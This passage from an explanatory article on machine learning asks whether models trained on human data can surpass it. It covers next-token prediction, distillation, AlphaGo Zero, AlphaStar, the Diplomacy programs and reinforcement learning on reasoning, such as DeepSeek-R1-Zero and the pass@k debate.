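Combining facts in one step was therefore much harder than learning them. Once the model writes "The director is Ana Ruiz", it only has to recall where she was born, which at least one expert knew. More examples of combined facts also improved accuracy, so training text that connects ideas within each field may help a model connect ideas between fields.

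All these figures come from simulated experts, and recalling two facts is far easier than combining two sciences. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a text predictor may need abilities that the writers of the text lacked. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write the entry "8,633, 89, 97", someone can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model that sees only "8,633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. A computer can multiply primes hundreds of digits long in an instant, but factoring the product is so hard that common encryption methods rely on that difficulty.

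The best possible prediction still matches the human distribution, which depends on the text so far. After "8,633", almost all of the probability belongs to 89, whether or not anyone could work that out in their head. Predicting what people wrote may therefore require computation that people can't do themselves.

Predicting ordinary text can be harder than writing it. Scientists run an experiment before they describe the results, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph that a model has to predict with a fixed number of layers per token. Predicting exactly which sums a person will get wrong is also harder than getting them wrong. Yudkowsky compares a model that can do this to an actress who plays another person's errors without being equally prone to them.

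He concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". Some commenters objected that this comparison makes little sense, because a task has no fixed level of intelligence, and people's own tasks, such as playing chess, also reward abilities beyond human level. Others defended a narrower reading, in which predicting text keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human ability. The narrower reading is enough to refute the claim that an imitator can't surpass its sources. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander similarly warns against inferring too much from the training objective, since people are also predictors in the sense that their brains predict what they will sense next.

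### Whether training finds these abilities

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested small versions of Yudkowsky's problem. A program calculated an output from a random 32-bit string, and a language model saw the string with some bits hidden. Running the program is easy, but to predict the output well, the model had to narrow down the possible values of the hidden bits as the output appeared. It learned to do this, although the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

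In an easier version, the program generated a sequence of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to use the visible probabilities and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. The program contained no method for estimating probabilities, so the model had learned to do something the program could not.

Training can also fail to find an ability that a network could represent. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers with up to about 50 million parameters to predict the output of pseudorandom number generators, which follow a fixed rule but produce numbers that look random. The models could predict generators with settings they had never seen, which no published attack could do without knowing some of those settings. But for generators with about a million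 (2^20) or more internal states, training made almost no progress within the fixed budget. Training succeeded only when the researchers started from a model trained on a smaller generator and mixed in easier examples.

The models also needed to see about ½√m numbers to reliably predict a generator with m internal states. For 2^22 states, that meant about 1,024 numbers. The standard generator in NumPy, a widely used programming library, has 2^128 states. If the same relation held, a model would have to see about 9 × 10^18 numbers.

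This difficulty extends beyond random-looking numbers. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites many experiments in which gradient descent failed to learn multi-step functions that transformers can easily represent. Rare problems also have little effect on the average loss. If one token in a billion depended on factoring, and the ability to factor reduced the loss on each of those tokens by 16 bits, the average loss would fall by only 0.000000016 bits per token. The objective would reward the ability, but other improvements would reduce the loss much more.

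### People and models at next-token prediction

By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read passages from the web and guess each token before seeing it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

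The gap was considerably smaller for tokens that were whole words. This may be because people struggled with the way models divide text into tokens, or because the whole-word tokens left out many rare names, whose frequencies models estimate better than people do. In a second experiment, participants estimated how likely each of two tokens was to be the real one, and again did worse than small models. But some participants found the scoring confusing, and people are often poor at stating exact probabilities.

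These models predicted text better than people but were still much worse at writing it coherently. Prediction requires giving suitable probabilities to all the possible continuations, whereas a writer needs to find only one good one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better because they store more general knowledge than people do. Knowing thousands of minor place names, for example, lowers a model's loss on web pages without making it better at planning.

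### Copying style without ability

An imitator can also learn the most visible features of its source and miss the ability behind them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell:

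| Training data added to the base model | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT's answers to varied questions | 10% | 15% |
| About 6,000 questions and answers by ChatGPT, similar to the test | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Training on varied answers had mainly taught the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

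Every answer in the imitation data shows ChatGPT's style, but any particular fact appears in few answers or none. The imitation data was also only about a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know may even teach it to guess, just as a model can learn to write that it has checked records it doesn't have. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from improving the base model than from adding imitation data.

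Distillation worked much better on reasoning in 2025. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by a Gemini model. It solved 15 of 30 problems from a US math competition, up from 8 before the training. DeepSeek trained another Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. That model scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with R1's 79.8%.

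These examples included the steps leading to an answer, whereas ChatGPT's answers often gave only the result. The student models were also larger and already had much more mathematical knowledge than the 2023 models, so it's hard to tell how much each change contributed. Still, a small amount of imitation can evidently do more than change a model's style if the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

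Neither a strong teacher nor a low imitation loss guarantees a better student. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a Qwen model learned to operate a computer from the recorded work of four other models. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the best student even though it was the hardest to imitate, with a training loss of 0.183 compared with 0.063 for the easiest. DeepSeek-V3.2 inspected its surroundings more before acting, a habit that was unfamiliar to the student and apparently useful to learn.

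*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for a weaker model trained to imitate a stronger model's successful work. Both models used the same harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools. After this training, the weaker model's average success rate fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, and it got worse on all seven tasks. Correcting its own attempts helped it catch up, much as DAgger helps an imitator that has strayed from its expert's path.

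## Game-playing systems that started from human games and then dropped them

A model that imitated weak chess players was rated up to 500 points higher than them because it averaged out their errors. Go programs gained far more by playing against themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and became even stronger.

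In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 board, each trying to control more of it than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, ways to play. A program can't check them all, so it has to pick out a few promising moves and judge positions without playing every line to the end.

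### AlphaGo

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo learned to do both:

1. **Imitation.** A "policy network" learned to predict people's moves from 30 million positions in online games. It got 57.0% right in positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, and RL made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
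3. **Judging positions.** The improved network then played itself millions of times. A "value network" learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game.
4. **Tree search.** During a real game, AlphaGo used its networks to look ahead before each move.

AlphaGo's search runs many simulations from the current position. At each turn in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves a person might play and shifts toward those that turn out well. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end from there.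 After the simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

In the third step, when the team trained the value network on complete human games, it memorized the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With positions from self-play, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. In the tree search, however, the original network that imitated human moves was a better guide than the stronger network from step 2. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

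AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, with no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), gave it a single network that outputs both a probability for each move and a prediction of the winner. Training repeats a loop:

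1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, it records the share of simulations that tried each move (π) and who eventually won (z, which is +1 or −1).
3. Gradient descent brings the network's move probabilities (p) closer to π, and its prediction of the winner (v) closer to z.
4. If the new network wins more than 55% of its games against the best one so far, it takes over the self-play.

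Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over all moves. The second part has the same form as the next-token loss, but the network is copying its own search instead of a person. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it captures a large group of stones and spends 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 75%. Once the network has learned to suggest the move immediately, later searches can spend their simulations on finding something better. At the beginning, the network's suggestions are useless, but the rules still determine who has won each game, which gives the network something to learn from.

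After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the team trained several network designs on the same self-play games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo rating points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, so these two changes could account for a very lopsided match.

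The team made a fairer comparison by training the same kind of network on human games. This network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, while AlphaGo Zero's predicted 49.0% after three days of self-play. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. Predicting people better had not made it the better player. (The human games in its training data were by amateurs.)

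That experiment compared self-play with imitation alone, not with self-play that starts from imitation. AlphaGo Master allows something closer to the second comparison. It used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and architecture but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, beat Master 89–11. Human games were clearly unnecessary for reaching this level. It is harder to tell whether they held Master back, because Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board.

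AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some that professionals had not known. It took much longer to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

Replacing human experience required a great deal of computation. At about 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations per move is more than a trillion simulations. By comparison, the part of AlphaGo that imitated human players had learned from 30 million positions. For Go, it was feasible to repeat the search that people had carried out over thousands of years, and the result was better than what they had found.

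### What made human games unnecessary

Go's rules are exact, so a program can work out what any sequence of moves leads to. Simulating a game takes little compute, and bad play does no damage. Every game also has a winner, which a program can determine without human judgment.

Self-play gives the learner an opponent that improves as it does. A beginner who played only against Lee Sedol would lose every time and learn almost nothing. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, and a result gives the most information, 1 bit, when a win and a loss are equally likely. OpenAI's randomly initialized *Minecraft* player had no such opponent and almost never earned a reward. Formal mathematics has exact rules and a clear test of success, but it doesn't automatically come with problems of the right difficulty.

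AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero then learned to play without being given the rules in advance, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It learned to predict what it needed for looking ahead, although it still had to play real games to find out who won. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a program from scratch without using tree search during training, and it reached about AlphaGo's level in five months on 7 GPUs.

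AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers supplied the rules and a network whose input matched the grid of the board. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) describes an objection by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who sees AlphaGo Zero as a hybrid of learning and built-in human knowledge. Marcus also points out that it couldn't adapt to variations of the game without more training.

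### StarCraft: human games as help with exploration

In the video game *StarCraft II*, players gather resources, construct buildings and direct armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that players have about 10^26 possible actions at each step. A typical game takes ten minutes and thousands of actions.

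The game has rules and a winner, but good strategies are hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a system has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it has to take many steps to build them and then learn to use them well. Until it can do both, aircraft make it more likely to lose, so RL trains it to avoid them. A copy of the system doesn't help if it hasn't discovered aircraft either.

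Google DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games. The imitator ranked above 84% of human players, and after 44 days of RL the final system ranked above 99.8%. During RL, the team penalized AlphaStar for departing from the imitator's choices and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player built the first 20 buildings and units.

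Plain self-play can cycle through strategies without improving when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so AlphaStar trained against a "league" that included its own past versions and systems that specialized in finding its weaknesses.

In a smaller experiment, the team added the human data one step at a time:

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without RL | 936 |
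| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never does anything scores 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418. RL without human data scored below 418. RL that started from an imitation-trained model scored only 84 points more than imitation alone, and continuing to use the human data during RL added another 520. OpenAI's *Minecraft* system also needed a penalty during RL for departing from the imitation-trained model it started from.

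The experiment used one map, one match-up and at most 10^10 steps of RL, so a longer run or a better method of exploration might have done more without human games. OpenAI Five beat a professional team at *Dota 2*, another complex video game, without learning from human games. However, people helped it explore in other ways. Vinyals and colleagues point out that its designers wrote rewards by hand, simplified some of the rules and programmed parts of its behavior.

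### Diplomacy: human games as information about people

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the support order matches the attack exactly. Players normally negotiate before each turn, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk and have to infer one another's plans from the moves.

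In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions per turn, and random ones are almost always bad. DORA therefore found new actions by taking ones that already looked good and changing the orders of a few neighboring units. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. This shows that a program can learn to play well without human data even when the number of possible actions is huge.

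The seven-player game went differently. The team had one copy of a program play against six copies of another. An equally strong player would score about 14.3%:

| One player | Six opponents | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, an earlier program that used human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
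| Program that began with human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that began with human games, then used self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did very well when playing among copies of itself but badly among unfamiliar players, including a version of itself that differed only in its random starting point. When two players can gain by attacking a third, one has to attack while the other supports, and it may not matter who does which as long as both expect the same arrangement. Each training run can settle on its own conventions, much as countries differ in which side of the road they drive on, and a system cannot work out people's conventions from the rules.

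Chess and Go are finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, suitable self-play algorithms approach a strategy that, if the game is balanced, doesn't lose on average to anyone. This guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, even if the program has unlimited computation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) gives language as the clearest example, since programs that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

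Their own program, Diplodocus, kept self-play close to human play. While planning, it treats each player as maximizing

expected score − λ × (divergence from the human imitator)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ determines how much it counts. If people choose action a with probability τ(a) and its expected score is Q(a), the best policy gives it a probability proportional to

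τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, but the second has an expected score 0.02 higher. With λ = 0.1, the policy picks the second action 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01, this rises to 45%, and with λ = 0.001 it is almost 100%. Diplodocus models the players as having a range of λ values, so some are more conventional than others. It usually chooses its own move with a very low λ, so it can play strongly while still predicting humanlike moves from the other players.

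Two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs, including DORA, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the Diplodocus versions ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players, but it was far ahead of DORA.

AlphaStar used the same kind of penalty for a different purpose. In *StarCraft*, human games showed strategies that a program could in principle discover for itself, so more computation, better exploration or handwritten rewards might replace the human games. In *Diplomacy*, human games also contained information about the other players that self-play could not supply.

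A program that starts from human games can lose what it learned about how people play if later training overwrites it. Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplomacy programs with the same architecture in games against a mixed group of others. DORA, which used no human data, scored 13%. A program that started from human games and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15%. The two versions of Diplodocus, which were penalized during training for departing from human play, scored 28% and 29%. Without the penalty, self-play made programs steadily worse at predicting human moves.

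*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that played the full game with negotiation. The team started with a language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on messages from 40,408 human games. Cicero chose its moves with a planner that had learned by self-play, again with a penalty for departing from human behavior. The planner also predicted what the other players would do and gave the language model a plan to write about, such as asking Italy to support an attack. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

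## Reinforcement learning on reasoning after pretraining on human text

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because even a terrible game of Go has a winner. A language model that answers a math problem with random tokens will be wrong practically every time. Developers therefore pretrain a model on human text, then apply RL with verifiable rewards. An automatic check computes these rewards by comparing a final answer with the known one, running tests on a program or verifying a formal proof.

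### Why rewards need a competent start

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 tries. The chance that 64 samples contain at least one success is

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

About one batch in 16 therefore contains a success for RL to reinforce. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, that share rises to 47%, so progress speeds up once it has begun.

Now suppose the success rate is one in 10^30, the chance that a model choosing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens will write one particular sequence of six. At a billion samples a second, the first success would take about 30 trillion years on average. Until then, every answer earns the same reward of zero, as with the silent lock. In this example, pretraining would have to raise the success rate by 27 orders of magnitude before RL could add the last three.

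### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried RL on a base model without first training it on worked examples. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would hold the model back, partly because people often leave out how they checked and reconsidered their work. They describe the resulting model, R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each round of training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, with its reasoning first and the final answer last.
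2. A program gave each answer a reward for being correct and another for following the required format.
3. The algorithm scored each answer against the others in its group of 16.
4. An update made the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

The score is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

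Like AlphaStar's designers, DeepSeek penalized its model for departing from a reference model. AlphaStar's reference was always the imitator of human players, but DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 rounds. The penalty therefore slowed R1-Zero's departure from the base model without permanently limiting it.

After 10,400 training rounds and about 5.3 million answers, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US competition for high school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning had become much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" were five to seven times as common as at the start. Training rewarded only right answers, so the model got no direct reward for checking its work.

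DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human-written reasoning examples, but started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers say this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. Some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero might have learned some of its reasoning from those models.

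To test whether this was necessary, the team applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had trained as an assistant. RL can therefore produce longer, better reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model. However, in early experiments on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, RL made answers longer and more repetitive but hardly more accurate. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that RL needs a large enough base model. Qwen2-Math-7B was no larger than those models, so what a model has learned in pretraining probably matters as well.

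The team also compared RL with distillation on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 rounds of RL, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, about 26 percentage points below the version trained to imitate R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The smaller model did better by copying good ways to reason that a much larger model had already found than by searching for them itself.

### Pass@k and the elicitation dispute

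R1-Zero's improvement could mean that RL taught the model new skills. Or RL may only have made the model use skills that it already had from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. The usual way to investigate this is to give both models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt,

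pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Here is an invented test with two problems:

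| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost its only way of solving problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while pass@256 fell.

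The RL-trained model solved almost no AIME problems that its base model couldn't also solve in enough attempts. On the two problems the team examined more closely, the base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from R1's reasoning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested, as one would expect if it had gained new abilities from R1.

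With hundreds of attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. The team therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

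Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The Invisible Leash?* that current RL can make a model's existing successes more reliable while causing the model to lose access to other correct solutions.

### Reasoning habits and random rewards

If RL mainly brings out what a base model can already do, the same training should have very different effects on different base models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors: checking results, going back after a dead end, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal. They applied the same RL to a Qwen model and a Llama model of the same size, using a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The Qwen model already showed some of these behaviors before RL, and it improved much more than the Llama model.

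A small amount of training on examples of the habits let Llama improve too, even when the answers in the examples were wrong. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages also worked when the team selected and rewrote the text to contain more of the habits. Human text evidently contains enough backtracking for some base models to learn it, although finished proofs seldom show it.

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

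The review gives three competing explanations:

- **An existing habit.** The algorithm's limit on the size of updates may favor answers that the model already tends to give. Qwen often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics.
- **Memorized problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. RL may have helped it recall answers it had seen.
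- **A strong starting model.** Some other models also gain from random rewards, and the effect of the limit on updates may be too small to explain the improvement.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) went further and replaced the math problems with random tokens and gave random rewards. An OLMo 2 model's final accuracy depended heavily on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. The researchers think the instruction prompts useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

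A higher score after RL is therefore weak evidence that the rewards taught a model anything, especially if the test is older than the model, which may have seen the answers in training. Memorization is a less likely explanation for R1-Zero, which scored 88.1% on a Chinese competition held after its base model's training data ended.

### When reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change their result. *ProRL* (2025), a study of longer training, found that it did. The extra training seems to help most where the base model is weak. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), hard problems add only modestly to a model's overall score during RL but do the most to extend what it can solve. The model first makes quick gains with small changes to its existing behavior. In an unfamiliar subject, those changes aren't enough,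 and the model needs longer training to adapt more deeply.

A fall in pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities either. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), researchers attribute the fall to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. They followed problems that the starting model had failed to solve and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL. They then updated the model only on problems it had failed in all of eight attempts. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's. (Many of these problems were probably not impossible for the base model, since one it solves 1% of the time will defeat it eight times in a row 92% of the time.)

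The gains and losses from RL can nearly cancel out. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports both for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing up to 256 attempts per problem. Averaged over five math benchmarks, the model lost the ability to solve 6.3% of the problems after RL and newly solved 5.4%. Some of this turnover is chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail in all 256 about 37% of the time.

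What the model learned before RL also affects the result. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL to models saved partway through pretraining raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school math problems. When a model was trained on worked solutions first, RL mostly made it more consistent. Models with a higher pass@k before RL also tended to have a higher one afterward, so the base model mattered even when RL extended its abilities.

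Partial credit can get RL started on problems that a base model never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested this on programming problems that the starting model failed in all of, say, 128 attempts. RL made no progress with a pass/fail reward. When training began with finer-grained rewards for partial progress and then switched to pass/fail, the model had little success for a long time before its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly perfect.

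RL can also extend a model's abilities by making each step of a long task more reliable. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but it would need an unrealistic number of attempts to match this. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) supports this account with theory and with experiments in which RL on solvable subtasks produced complex reasoning that the base model had lacked.

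This may explain why RL looks better on tasks where a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of interaction might take RL further than single answers had. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), RL-trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased. The result held for three RL algorithms and several models with up to 8 billion parameters, on tasks including a grid game and multi-turn programming. It is the most direct 2026 evidence against treating the base model as a fixed limit on what RL can achieve, although much larger models may behave differently.

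Researchers have also looked for new abilities inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed models' outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The findings are compatible, since a model could develop new ways to organize its reasoning while doing arithmetic much as before.

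The effect of RL therefore depends on the task and the length of training. Short training on familiar math problems mostly makes rare solutions common, though the model loses a few solutions. Longer training can add abilities if the problems are hard but within reach, particularly in unfamiliar subjects and on tasks with many steps.

### A system that sets its own problems

R1-Zero needed a large supply of problems with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that generates its own by writing short programs. A computer runs each program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output for the same input. The system then makes three kinds of puzzle:

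- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

The same model proposes the puzzles and solves them. It earns a reward for correct solutions and for proposing puzzles it can solve only some of the time. These puzzles play a similar role to the evenly matched opponent in self-play, since they get harder as the model improves.

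The "zero" in the title refers only to human-made problems. The algorithm starts from a pretrained language model, which can already write programs. An untrained model would propose random tokens, which would rarely run. People also chose the programming language and the three kinds of puzzle.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies a method similar to AlphaZero's to formal mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The facts already established and the goals still to prove correspond to the position on a Go board, and each move is a command that advances the proof. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof will need, and a tree search tries the promising moves. The system loses one point per move, so training favors short proofs.

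Unlike Go, mathematics has no single starting position that leads to everything worth learning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how they combined human and machine-generated material:

| Stage | Training material | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens | Code and mathematical text |
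| Imitation | About 300,000 proof positions with the next move | Human proofs in Mathlib, a public Lean library |
| Main RL | About 80 million formal problems | A Gemini model's translations of about 1 million problems in ordinary language |
| Main RL | Proofs and disproofs | AlphaProof's own search, checked by Lean |
| RL on one hard problem | Variants of that problem | Generated by a language model |

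Gemini's translations didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can learn from by proving or disproving it. Errors that would have spoiled a set of examples to imitate were harmless here, and some may have added variety.

The main RL stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 20 days on 4,000 of Google's AI chips. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations per search. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. This resembles a pass@k comparison in which the trained system stays ahead, except that the earlier versions had already gone through part of the RL.

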